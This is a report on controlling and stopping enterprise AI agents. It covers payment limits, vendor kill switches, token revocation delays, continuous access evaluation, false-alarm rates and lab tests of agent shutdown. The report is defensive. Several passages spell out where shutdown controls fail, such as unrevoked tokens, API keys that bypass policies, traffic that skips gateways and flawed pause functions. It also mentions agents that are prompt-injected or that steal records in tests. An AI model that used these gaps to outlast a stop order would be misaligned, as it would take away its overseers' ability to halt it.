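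Requiring a person to approve every action takes a lot of time. If the 40 agents make 1,000 payments a day and each approval takes one minute, approvals take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time clerks can handle. If only 30 of those payments are above $10,000, approving just those takes half an hour. Clerks who approve hundreds of similar requests may also stop reading them carefully.

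Approval is most useful when the clerk sees the original invoice and the supplier's bank details. If she sees only the agent's summary, she may approve a payment based on the same false information that misled the agent.

### Small payments that add up

A limit on each payment doesn't restrict the total. Thirty payments of $9,900 would each pass the check and together cost the company $297,000. At 1,000 payments a day, the invoice agents could in theory send out $10 million daily without any payment exceeding the limit. Okta includes dollar amounts and quantity limits among the rules its product can apply, but its $10,000 example covers only single invoices.

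The company could add a daily cap. If the 40 agents normally pay out $400,000 a day, or $10,000 each, a cap of $25,000 per agent would limit the losses from one faulty agent, but all 40 together could still pay out $1 million. A per-agent cap would also do almost nothing to limit short-lived agents, since each new one starts from zero. A cap of $500,000 on the whole role would limit the total in both cases.

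Software has to count the payments in one place and reserve the money as it approves each payment. Suppose the agents have already paid out $495,000 and all 40 request another $5,000 at once. If the system compares each request with the same old total, it approves all of them and the day's payments reach $695,000. If it reserves each amount before checking the next request, it approves only one.

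A patient thief could stay below any reasonable cap. Stealing $2,000 a day would look like normal variation in a daily total of $400,000, but would add up to $40,000 over 20 working days. Capping payments to new suppliers or recently changed bank accounts would catch more of this, as would checking a random sample of payments.

Limits on separate roles can also fail in combination. Companies often divide financial tasks so that the person who adds a supplier can't also pay it, and they can separate agents' tasks the same way with two blueprints. But if one agent registers a fake supplier because of a forged document, another may pay the supplier's invoices without exceeding its permissions. Requiring an employee to confirm new bank details with the supplier by phone would add a check that doesn't depend on either agent.

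## What a kill switch turns off

A company may discover that an AI agent has been paying a supplier's invoices into the wrong account, for example when a clerk phones the supplier and learns that it never changed its bank details. Vendors sell kill switches for stopping agents in such emergencies. Most of these switches cut off an agent's access to other systems, but they leave its program running and don't reverse payments it has already made.

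### The parts of a complete stop

Suppose an administrator decides at 9:05 to stop agent 17. The agent received a one-hour token at 9:00 and has an open session in the payment system. It has also scheduled 20 payments for noon and asked a second agent to look up a supplier's bank details. To stop all of this, the company has to do six things.

1. Refuse new tokens. The identity provider rejects agent 17 the next time it signs in, but the agent can still use its current token until 10:00.
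2. Revoke existing tokens. The identity provider cancels the current token early, and the payment system stops accepting it.
3. End open sessions. Some applications check a token once and then keep the user signed in with a session of their own, which can outlast the token. Each application has to end its own session.
4. Halt the process. Whoever runs the server or agent platform ends the agent's program. Until then, the agent can work on files it has already downloaded and use any key that the identity provider doesn't control.
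5. Stop queued work and other agents. Someone cancels the noon payments and stops the second agent, which has its own identity and tokens.
6. Undo what the agent did. Employees correct the company's records, try to recover wrong payments and tell the people affected.

Doing only some of these leaves gaps. If the administrator revokes the token but doesn't refuse new ones, agent 17 can sign in again. Ending its process doesn't stop a thief who has copied its token to another computer. Cutting off all its access won't stop the noon payments if the payment system has already accepted them and will send them itself.

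Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE Research, said at Okta's conference in September that a kill switch stops an agent's future actions but doesn't necessarily account for what the agent has already changed or the work it has set off elsewhere. Wilson (2026), in *AI agent security goes beyond access*, reports that Case also described an asset management company that found about 13,000 agents on its systems and considered only 1,000 of them valid. If a kill switch works only on registered agents, such a company would have to register the other 12,000 before it could use the switch on them, or cancel their credentials directly.

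Open sessions are easy to overlook because the identity provider doesn't control them. In its advice on removing people's access, Microsoft tells companies to make sure applications revoke their own session tokens and stop accepting Entra tokens that are still valid. An application can do this automatically if Entra sends it a list of disabled accounts, but only after the next update. The same problem arises when an agent uses a paired user account to work in an application that keeps its own sessions.

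### Okta: from three manual steps to a block at the gateway

When Okta released Okta for AI Agents in April, it promised "an instant kill switch" and "containment across every system". A month earlier, it had announced Universal Logout for AI Agents, a feature it said could "instantly revoke all access tokens".

In a support article that was online in June, Okta told administrators that the kill switch was a manual process with three steps. They had to disable the agent's record, then the application linked to it, and then the authorization server that issued its tokens. After that, the agent couldn't get new tokens, but its existing tokens stayed valid until they expired, unless the administrator also revoked them.

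By this description, the switch blocked new tokens but did none of the other steps on the list. An administrator had to revoke existing tokens separately and could easily forget to in an emergency. The last step, disabling the authorization server, could also affect other agents. If all 40 invoice agents got their payment tokens from the same server, disabling it to stop agent 17 would cut off the other 39.

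Also in June, Okta described the switch in a blog post as "a single action" that cut off access across connected resources. It limited this claim to agents that connect through Okta, and acknowledged that most AI coding assistants weren't built to sign in through an identity provider. Many use keys stored in configuration files, and the switch wouldn't cancel those keys.

Okta has since closed part of the gap with its Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and their tools. In July, Okta said that revoking an agent's access at the gateway would block new connections without downtime for other agents. Releasebot's *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new "Runtime Kill Switch" in the release notes for 2 December. Once an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds.

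This works even if the agent's token hasn't expired, according to Okta's documentation. The gateway checks both that the token is valid and that the agent is still active. If agent 17 reached the payment system only through the gateway, the token it received at 9:00 would stop working soon after the administrator deactivated the agent at 9:05.

The gateway also logs each request it refuses because an administrator deactivated the agent after the agent got its token. If these entries were still appearing at 9:30, an investigator would know that either agent 17's program was still running or someone else was using its token.

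As of 2 December, Okta had released the new switch only in Preview, the environment where customers test changes before they reach production. The switch doesn't cover requests that bypass the gateway. Deactivating an agent also leaves its credentials in place, so if a thief has copied agent 17's private key, the company should replace the key before reactivating the agent.

An administrator still has to operate the switch. Okta said in June that automatic triggers were coming, but it probably hasn't released them yet. They don't appear in Okta's release highlights for April to July, in the September to November entries in Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026), or in the December notes.

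On its product page in November, Okta offered a kill switch to "rapidly revoke access", a more cautious promise than the "instant" one in April. It also called the switch "programmatic", which suggests that customers could write software to trigger it automatically.

### Microsoft: one agent, one blueprint or every agent

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable a single Microsoft Entra agent identity, disable a blueprint, or use Conditional Access policies to block every agent identity in the company.

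The right level depends on what went wrong. If agent 17 has followed hidden instructions in an invoice, the administrator can disable its identity and leave the other 39 agents working. If a thief has stolen the credential that all 40 agents share, disabling agent 17 isn't enough, because the thief can sign in as agent 18. The administrator should instead disable the blueprint, which, according to Microsoft, prevents all its agent identities from authenticating. That would also stop all invoice payments by these agents. If they make 1,000 payments spread evenly over 24 hours, a two-hour shutdown would delay about 83.

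Blocking every agent takes three policies. One blocks agent identities, another blocks the user accounts paired with agents, and a third stops employees from signing in to agents or having agents act for them.

Administrators following Microsoft's instructions create each policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. This is sensible because a mistake could stop every agent in the company. But an administrator who followed the steps for the first time during an attack, and forgot to turn the policies on, would not stop any agents. Creating and testing the policies in advance is safer.

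A policy aimed at agent identities could miss some agents. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's tools for building agents, may have given agents ordinary program accounts, called service principals, instead of agent identities. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities might push developers to use these accounts for new agents, which would make those agents harder to recognize.

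#### Tokens that Entra has already issued

According to Microsoft's instructions, disabling an agent blocks sign-ins and new tokens, but the instructions don't cover what happens to tokens the agent already holds. Entra access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026).

Entra can end access sooner through a feature called continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, Entra can signal the application to stop accepting the tokens Entra has issued for that account. This works only if the application supports the feature.

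This protection is limited for programs. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists disabling or deleting a service principal among the events that can end access early. But the feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, and the program's developer has to opt in. It might cover agent identities, since they are service principals, but Microsoft doesn't mention them on that page.

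Disabling an invoice agent might stop only part of its work at first. After an administrator disabled agent 17, it could quickly lose access to the company's mailbox, which it reads through Graph, but still send orders to another vendor's payment system until its token for that system expired. The agent would then stop reading new invoices before it stopped making payments, which are the greater danger.

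A company therefore shouldn't assume that the "Disable" button revokes tokens. It can find out by disabling a test agent that holds a fresh token and checking which applications still accept the agent's requests.

#### Marking an agent as compromised

Entra also has a report that lists agents with suspicious activity. An administrator can confirm there that an agent is compromised, which raises its risk level to high, according to Microsoft, but doesn't by itself cut off the agent's access. Microsoft warns that if the company has no policy that blocks risky agents, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after Entra has flagged it. The administrator also has to disable the agent unless such a policy is already in force.

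Descriptions of the report differ on whether administrators can use it to end an agent's sessions. AdminDroid, a vendor of administration tools for Microsoft 365, lists a "Revoke sessions" action that immediately ends all the agent's sessions. Microsoft lists four other actions: confirm the compromise, mark the agent as safe, dismiss the risk or disable the agent. AdminDroid may be describing a different version of the screen. Administrators who plan to rely on the button should check that it exists and test what it ends.

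### ServiceNow and Veza

ServiceNow sells AI Control Tower, which finds, monitors and governs agents from many vendors. The company aims to match the response to the risk and to the work that depends on the agent. Bhakti Pitre, the ServiceNow vice president responsible for AI platform security, said of kill switches, "It's not on and off" (Anthony, 2026, *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*).

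Pitre gave two examples. An agent that stops producing results may only need a pause while someone investigates. An agent allowed to offer customers discounts of up to 10 percent needs to be stopped immediately if it starts offering 100 percent after a prompt injection attack.

ServiceNow can also reduce an agent's permissions instead of stopping it, using technology from Veza, which analyzes who and what can access a company's systems. In the discount example, an administrator might remove the agent's right to change prices but let it keep answering questions about deliveries. This would keep most of the service running, but it is a poor choice if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker could misuse the remaining permissions. Tokens that contain the old permissions might also keep working until they expire.

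Pitre said that ServiceNow was working with Okta to secure agents' session tokens and identities. ServiceNow needs such partners because, in most companies, another vendor issues the tokens. AI Control Tower might detect that agent 17 had broken a rule, but if Okta issued the agent's token, Okta would have to revoke it. Any gaps in Okta's kill switch would then limit ServiceNow's response.

ServiceNow mainly adds information about what a stop would disrupt, since it can map an agent to the business processes that rely on it. On the last day of the month, for example, the map could show that the company can't close its accounts until the invoice agents finish. A manager might then pause one agent and have a clerk take over its invoices, instead of disabling all 40. The map has to be accurate before an emergency, since nobody will have time to correct it during one.

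### Halting the program itself

Identity providers usually can't shut down an agent's program, because it runs on someone else's platform. If an administrator deletes an agent in Okta, for example, the agent still exists on the platform where its developers built it. Without a valid token it may be harmless, but it could still use old keys, send data it has already collected, or run up charges for its AI model.

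The operator of the server or cloud platform can send the program a shutdown request, which gives it time to save its work and close its connections, or force it to stop immediately. A malfunctioning agent may not respond to the request, so operators often force a stop if the program is still running after a short wait. They also have to turn off automatic restarts, which many cloud platforms use to recover programs after a crash but which would also bring back a stopped agent.

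Some platform switches are much broader. Microsoft tells customers to block Security Copilot, its AI product for security staff, by deleting all the computing capacity they have bought for it. This blocks the agents, but it also shuts down Security Copilot, which the security team might want to use to investigate the incident. Anyone with one of eight administrator roles can turn the product back on by creating new capacity.

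MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, offers a kill switch that falls between access control and a forced stop. When a customer quarantines an agent, all of MuleSoft's "Model Proxies", which sit between agents and AI models, block its traffic at the same time. An agent that can't reach its model can't decide what to do next, even if its program is still running. MuleSoft says that other agents also refuse the quarantined agent's requests and that automatic retries stop working.

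The protection depends on all of the agent's traffic going through MuleSoft. An agent with its own key to an AI model could bypass the proxies. The second agent, which agent 17 asked to look up bank details, could also finish that task without contacting agent 17 again if it had accepted the request before the quarantine.

MuleSoft says that a single "Restore" action returns a quarantined agent to its exact earlier state, so a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of repairs. If that holds in practice, customers can act on weaker evidence. Suppose a manipulated invoice agent would cost the company $25,000 and a stop would prevent the whole loss. If a needless stop costs $500, the company should stop the agent once the chance of manipulation exceeds about 2 percent. If a needless stop costs $5,000, the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

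| Part of a complete stop | Okta | Microsoft Entra | MuleSoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new tokens | Yes | Yes | No, it blocks traffic instead |
| Revoke existing tokens | By hand, or blocked at the gateway in Preview | Confirmed for some programs using Microsoft Graph, but not specifically for agents | No, it blocks traffic instead |
| End sessions in applications | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |
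| Halt the process | No | No, but some Microsoft platforms have their own switches | No, but it cuts the agent off from its model |
| Stop queued work and other agents | Not with one agent's switch | A blueprint's switch stops agents of the same type from signing in | Blocks retries and new requests to other agents |
| Undo actions | No | No | Restores the agent, not other systems |

The table covers each company's main switch for a single agent or blueprint. A customer could combine switches, for example by disabling agent 17 in Entra, stopping its program on the cloud platform and canceling its scheduled payments in the payment system. Few employees have administrator access to all three systems, so the customer would need a written procedure that lists the steps in order and names who can perform each one.

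### What laws and official guidance ask for

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires more than most vendors' kill switches provide. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system can "come to a halt in a safe state". An identity provider that refuses new tokens doesn't meet that standard by itself, because the agent may lose its access halfway through a task.

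The law's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and decisions about people's credit, but not the ordinary payment of suppliers. So the hypothetical company's invoice agents would probably fall outside Article 14, while an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

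*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, non-binding guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US agency CISA and their partners, recommends two measures that would make a kill switch less critical: credentials that expire when each job is done, and human approval for each high-impact action. With expiring credentials, an administrator who disables agent 17 has at most one job's worth of access left to worry about. The approval requirement keeps the most harmful payments from going out while the administrator is still disabling the agent.

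### Why a sudden stop can do harm

Paying an invoice takes at least two actions in two systems. Agent 17 records the payment in the company's accounts, then sends a payment order to the bank. If an administrator cuts off its access between those steps, the accounts show that the company has paid the $4,200 packaging invoice, but the supplier has received nothing. The other 39 agents will skip the invoice because it looks paid. The company may not notice until the supplier complains or stops delivering.

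Reversing the order can instead cause a double payment. If agent 17 sends the money first and loses access before recording the payment, the invoice still looks unpaid. Another agent may then pay it again, leaving the supplier with $8,400.

How often a shutdown catches a payment halfway depends on the gap between recording the payment and sending it. If the gap is two seconds and the agents make 1,000 payments spread evenly over a day, stopping all 40 agents at a random moment has about a 2 percent chance of catching one halfway. If the agents must wait ten minutes for a clerk's approval before sending each recorded payment, about seven payments will be in the gap at any moment.

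Ordinary software has the same weakness. SailPoint sells software for managing employees' access, and its *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns customers who have turned on early revocation that long operations will fail if someone disables the software's own account while they are still running. Without early revocation, an operation might finish using its old token, so the delay that weakens a kill switch against an attacker can also give legitimate work time to finish.

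#### Designing a payment that can stop safely

A company can make a sudden stop much less harmful by changing how the agent pays.

1. Agent 17 marks the invoice as "payment pending" and gives the payment a unique reference number.
2. It sends the payment order to the bank with that number.
3. When the bank confirms the payment, the agent marks the invoice as paid.

If someone stops the agent after the first step, the invoice stays pending, and the other agents leave it alone. A clerk can later ask the bank about the reference number. If the bank has made the payment, the clerk marks the invoice as paid. If not, the clerk checks the supplier's details and sends the order again under the same number. If the bank refuses to process the same number twice, this also keeps the company from paying twice when both the clerk and a restarted agent send the order.

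Agent 17 can't do this repair while it has no access. A clerk or a separate program has to do it, using an account that the kill switch doesn't disable. If the company gave the repair to another agent made from the invoice blueprint, disabling the blueprint would stop the repair as well.

The administrator can also let an agent finish its current payment before cutting it off. This is a good choice for an agent that has become slow or stopped producing useful results. But if an attacker controls the agent, the current payment may be fraudulent, so the company should stop the agent immediately, even if that leaves a few invoices half-finished. This is another reason to distinguish, as Pitre does, between pausing an agent and pulling the plug.

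Restoring an agent needs similar care. Suppose MuleSoft's quarantine freezes agent 17 just after it sends a payment but before the bank's confirmation arrives. If the agent resumes in exactly the same state, it may treat the payment as failed and send it again. The reference number would prevent a double payment only if the agent reuses it instead of creating a new one.

### Undoing what the agent did

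Wilson notes that after stopping an agent, a company may have to find every system it affected and return each one to a state that employees can trust. The company has to search the logs for the agent's identity and for the identities of any agents it gave work to. If the stopped agent told another agent to update a supplier's bank details, the log may show the change only under the other agent's name.

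Restoring a backup is rarely a good way to undo errors in a system that many people use. If the company restored its accounts to their 9:00 state, it would erase agent 17's false entries and also every correct entry that clerks and other agents had made since. Accountants normally add a correcting entry for each mistake instead, which takes longer but keeps a record of what happened.

Actions that reach people outside the company are harder to reverse. A scheduled payment may take one click to cancel, but once it has been sent, recovering it may require help from the bank and the recipient. In Pitre's discount example, an administrator can stop the agent in time to protect later sales, but the company still has to decide whether to honor the free orders customers have already placed. If an agent has emailed confidential contract terms to the wrong supplier, the company can only ask the supplier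 to delete them.

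## How fast an agent can be stopped

The longer a faulty agent keeps its access, the more the company has to undo. The delay before the agent loses all access has four parts:

delay = time to notice + time to decide + time for the order to reach every system + remaining life of tokens already issued

The delay in minutes multiplied by the agent's calls per minute gives the number of further calls it can make.

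The last part matters only for systems that don't act on the order, such as a payment system that checks only a token's signature and expiry time. The third part includes the administrator's steps, so a manual procedure like the one Okta described in June lengthens it.

### An invoice agent with 60-minute tokens

An invoice agent makes 30 calls a minute, such as opening an invoice or looking up an order. A clerk notices a wrong payment after 10 minutes, and an administrator takes 5 more to decide to stop the agent. The stop command reaches the identity provider at once, but nobody revokes the token that the agent already holds.

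The agent could have received that 60-minute token at any time in the past hour, so on average 30 minutes remain. The average delay is therefore 10 + 5 + 0 + 30 = 45 minutes, enough time for 1,350 more calls. In the worst case, the agent renewed its token just before the order, and the delay is 75 minutes.

| Token lifetime | Further calls on average | Further calls at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,350 | 2,250 |
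| 15 minutes | 675 | 900 |
| 5 minutes | 525 | 600 |
| Any, if every system revokes at once | 450 | 450 |

With 5-minute tokens, the agent makes 450 of its 525 calls, or 86 percent, in the time it takes to notice the problem and decide to act. Perfect revocation would prevent only the other 75, while noticing the problem in 5 minutes instead of 10 would prevent 150.

The number of unauthorized requests an agent can make before it is stopped depends as much on its request rate as on the delay in stopping it. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares a person who makes one request a second with software that makes 10,000. During a 60-second delay, the person can make 60 unauthorized requests and the software 600,000.

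### Shorter tokens

Shortening token lifetimes requires no change to applications that already check expiry times, but it puts more load on the identity provider and makes agents more vulnerable to its outages. Forty agents running around the clock together renew their tokens 960 times a day with 60-minute tokens and 11,520 times with five-minute tokens. If the identity provider fails for 10 minutes, about seven of the 40 agents lose access with 60-minute tokens, compared with all 40 with five-minute tokens.

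*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) presents tokens that expire after 5 minutes as one option for agents, though each renewal adds a delay. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes a supercomputer interface that can't cancel a token early and relies on very short token lifetimes instead.

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes, which it called a "blunt object", and found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk. It was mainly concerned with people using programs like Outlook. An agent that processes invoices overnight has no user to inconvenience, but a failed token renewal can still interrupt its work.

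Some platforms also set a minimum lifetime for credentials. Amazon's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, according to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which describes a prototype for controlling agents' changes to cloud systems.

A token can instead expire after a fixed number of calls, as South suggests. With a limit of 50, the invoice agent would need a new token every 100 seconds and could make at most 50 calls after the order. If it sped up to 3,000 calls a minute, it could still make only 50 calls after the order, whereas a 5-minute token would allow up to 15,000.

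Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls per time step. After its access was revoked, the agent made 6,000 more calls if its token lasted 60 steps, and 50 if it had to renew access every 50 calls. These results follow arithmetically from the settings, so they don't measure how a real system performs. The 50-call limit required a renewal on 2 percent of calls, and a 10-call limit would raise that to 10 percent. An attacker could use the 50 remaining calls for the most harmful actions.

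### Checking each token with the issuer

An application can check a token with the identity provider each time an agent presents it, a process known in OAuth as introspection. A revoked token then fails on the next call. But if 40 agents each make 30 calls a minute, the identity provider has to handle about 1.7 million checks a day.

Microsoft Entra doesn't offer introspection, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post about tests by the security company ERNW. Microsoft's reason is that an extra request to check the token on every call would use too many resources at its scale. Entra also lacks OAuth's standard endpoint for revoking tokens. Adding one would help little, because revocation requests would reach only Entra, and applications check Entra's tokens without contacting it.

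Applications can reduce the load by reusing an answer for a few seconds. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker* holds the only credentials that can change the company's cloud systems, and every five seconds it checks with a central service whether earlier approvals are still valid. Looking up the stored answer takes 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for a new request. In tests, a revocation took effect after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. The invoice agent would make one to three calls in that time.

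The broker also has drawbacks. It added 28 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud, mostly because of other checks. If the broker fails, no agent can change anything. It revokes approvals through one shared counter, so each revocation cancels every outstanding approval, including those of healthy agents. Okta's gateway, by contrast, can cut off a single agent.

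### Continuous access evaluation

When continuous access evaluation works, Entra notifies the application that an account has been disabled. The application then refuses the account's token and sends the program back to Entra, which won't issue another.

Microsoft aims to deliver notices in near real time but warns that one can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. In that time the invoice agent could make up to 450 calls, as many as during noticing and deciding combined.

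ERNW measured shorter times. Its testers triggered each documented event, then tried the token every 10 seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Blocks based on network location worked immediately. The testers used people's accounts and repeated each test only three times, so the figures are a rough guide to how quickly agents could be stopped.

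Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could read, only 33 supported the feature, including Power BI and Azure DevOps. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of supporting it. Outside vendors have no public way to add the feature to their own applications, so another company's payment system generally can't use it. Even when a service supports the feature, the program requesting a token can ask for an ordinary one instead, and so can a thief who holds a refresh token.

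Microsoft also excludes managed identities from the Graph-only protection it offers programs.

#### Long tokens that depend on revocation

A token under continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft no longer relies on expiry to end access. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* gives 24 hours for programs. Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that a long token that Entra can cancel is safer than a short one that can only expire. Insinuator is more skeptical, because continuous access evaluation doesn't cover everything and is not always immediate.

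A 24-hour token that can be revoked stops an agent sooner, on average, than a 60-minute token that can't, but only if revocation fails less than about 3.5 percent of the time. This assumes that revocation takes five minutes when it works. When it fails, the 24-hour token has 12 hours left on average, compared with 30 minutes for the 60-minute token. Even if failures are rare, the longer token's worst case is 24 hours, or 43,200 calls at 30 calls a minute, compared with 60 minutes for the shorter one.

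In at least one informal test, a program's long-lived token still worked after the program's account was deleted (Michev, *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*). The test is undated and used a token issued to a signed-in person, so Microsoft's rules for programs may not have applied.

Administrators can shorten the lifetime of people's tokens to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often those people must sign in. They can't do this for agents, because Microsoft lists sign-in frequency as unsupported for agent identities. They can instead turn off continuous access evaluation for particular programs, but this also removes early revocation.

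### Shared Signals

Continuous access evaluation builds on the Shared Signals Framework, a set of OpenID Foundation standards that let one system notify others of events such as the end of a session. The sender can push each signed message to the receivers, or the receivers can poll the sender for waiting messages. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, supports both methods experimentally.

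A revocation message can arrive without stopping an agent. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a test system on 16 servers, with eight gateways controlling access to files and a database. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

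Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery, but 112 of 225 calls still went through and changed data. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separate set-ups, and no call succeeded when the connection worked. The researchers had assigned those 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so the share isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice.

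A repeat of the test used an agent that chose its own next step after each result. When all connections worked, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made after revocation. With one connection cut, the agent made 344 successful calls, 145 of which changed data.

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when every gateway confirms it and nothing changes afterwards. They suggest pausing new calls for high-impact work until the confirmations arrive. Polling doesn't automatically repair a failed push, because it won't return a message the receiver has already acknowledged.

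| Method | Time to take effect | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Up to the token's full lifetime | Applications that check expiry times |
| Checking with the issuer | The next call, or seconds if the application reuses answers | Applications and gateways built to ask, but not through Entra |
| Continuous access evaluation | Mostly seconds to 5 minutes in tests, up to 15 minutes according to Microsoft | 33 Microsoft services for people, and only Microsoft Graph for programs |
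| Shared Signals | Depends on each receiver, and Liu and colleagues tested completeness rather than speed | Systems that implement the standards, such as Keycloak |

### Measured times for agents

The available measurements of how fast agents can be stopped come from prototypes and small laboratory tests. Microsoft and Okta don't appear to have published measured revocation times for agents using their products.

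Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested the whole sequence from alert to cutoff on Google Cloud. The attacking program had a valid token, so only detection could stop it. It logged in to a decoy server that no legitimate program had a reason to use. The decoy's alert caused a gateway to revoke the program's access, and the gateway refused the program's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. Another program completed all 100 of its requests. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. Each figure is a single observation.

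Detection took much longer in a second test, in which several agents attacked the system together. The gateway handed out a fake access key as bait, which could expose an agent only when the agent used it. Three agents used the key, and the gateway cut each off on first use, which came 39, 54 and 59 seconds after it had handed out the key.

Ghifiardi also tested whether the trap prevented theft. In 20 sessions without protection, the agent stole the records every time. Closing the leak that exposed the real key prevented theft in all 20 sessions of a second group. Adding the trap in a third group couldn't reduce thefts further, but it identified and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. All the tests used small AI models against a simulated database, so a stronger agent might behave differently.

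### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger can remove the time to decide and shorten the time to notice. If software flags the invoice agent within one minute and stops it without asking anyone, the agent makes 105 further calls on average instead of 525, assuming 5-minute tokens.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that could trigger revocation, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of calls. Software can reliably tell when a task has ended, so revoking access then carries little risk of error. Revoking access because of an abnormal pattern is riskier, since legitimate work such as month-end closing may also look abnormal.

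Microsoft customers can set a policy that automatically blocks agents Entra rates as risky. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, Entra applies the policy when an agent requests a token. An agent that becomes risky just after renewing its token could therefore keep working for an hour, unless continuous access evaluation ends its access sooner. An agent that signs in with an API key bypasses the policy.

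Risk ratings also take time to calculate. ERNW found that revoking a human user's access after a high-risk rating often took two to five minutes, even in services that reacted to other events within seconds.

### False alarms

Suppose a company has 3,000 agents, about as many as ClickUp has, and one agent in 10,000 fails on a given day. That is 0.3 failures a day, or about two a week. The company's detection software catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy agents each day.

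The software then stops about 30 healthy agents and 0.27 faulty ones a day, so about one alarm in 112 is real. Employees who investigate so many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

The failure rate is an assumption. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) reports that 41 percent of organizations have had a security incident caused by an agent, but that figure can't replace the assumption because it isn't a rate per agent per day.

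Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 8 percent. The company could also require two independent warnings before it stops an agent. If each were as accurate as the original software, about 45 percent of alarms would be real, but the company would catch only 81 percent of failures. Two warnings based on the same log are unlikely to be independent, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

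If stopping an agent after a real alarm prevents a $25,000 loss, as in the MuleSoft example, stopping agents on these alarms saves money only when a needless stop costs less than about $225.

Stopping an agent by mistake also interrupts its work while access is restored. Microsoft warns that when an administrator disables a person's account and then immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the same delays apply to the user accounts that Microsoft pairs with agents, 30 false alarms a day could leave agents without email access for a combined 20 hours.

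AI agents can also set off alarms that ordinary software wouldn't. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found on the system, and the gateway cut it off. Decoys usually rely on the assumption that only an intruder would touch them, which doesn't hold for an agent that tries whatever looks useful.

### Pausing an agent or removing its write access

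Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in the tests. If each of the 30 false alarms a day led to such a block, the company would lose 7.5 of its 72,000 daily agent hours. But someone has to review each alarm before the block ends, because a real attacker would probably return. In the group attack, agents tried the fake key again minutes after the gateway cut them off.

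Another option is to let the agent read but not change anything. The invoice agent could keep matching invoices to orders while a clerk made the payments. Like other partial stops, this is a poor choice if an attacker controls the agent.

Removing one of an agent's permissions can take longer than disabling its account. Entra notifies applications when an account is disabled, but Insinuator notes that the documented list of reported events doesn't include removing a role or group membership. Microsoft says that changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange and SharePoint. Entra's access policies can only block agents acting under their own identity, not partly restrict them. A company that wants to stop payments quickly but keep the agent reading should block payments in the payment system, or in a gateway in front of it.

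The pause function in an agent's own software is less reliable. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five another action planned for the same step could go ahead during the pause. For example, an agent waiting for approval to pay one supplier could pay another.

When Khan ran the frameworks with real AI models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that holds every action until the person decides. In the tests, it added about one millisecond per change and blocked all the faults, as long as every action went through it.

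To stop an action that an agent has already scheduled, operators need a block in the system that will carry it out. Zhu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. The action still took effect after they canceled the task, and also after they withdrew the agent's authority at the source. It failed only when they had also installed a block in the receiving system.

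## What surveys show about companies' control of their agents

Surveys provide most of the evidence on how many companies have a gateway that can cut off an agent, and how many would know which agent to stop. Laboratory tests can show how fast a gateway works, but not these numbers. Companies that sell security or identity products paid for many of the surveys.

In November 2026, the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders how they would stop a misbehaving agent. Two out of three couldn't stop one in a single step, according to *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026).

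### Gather's survey of 214 leaders

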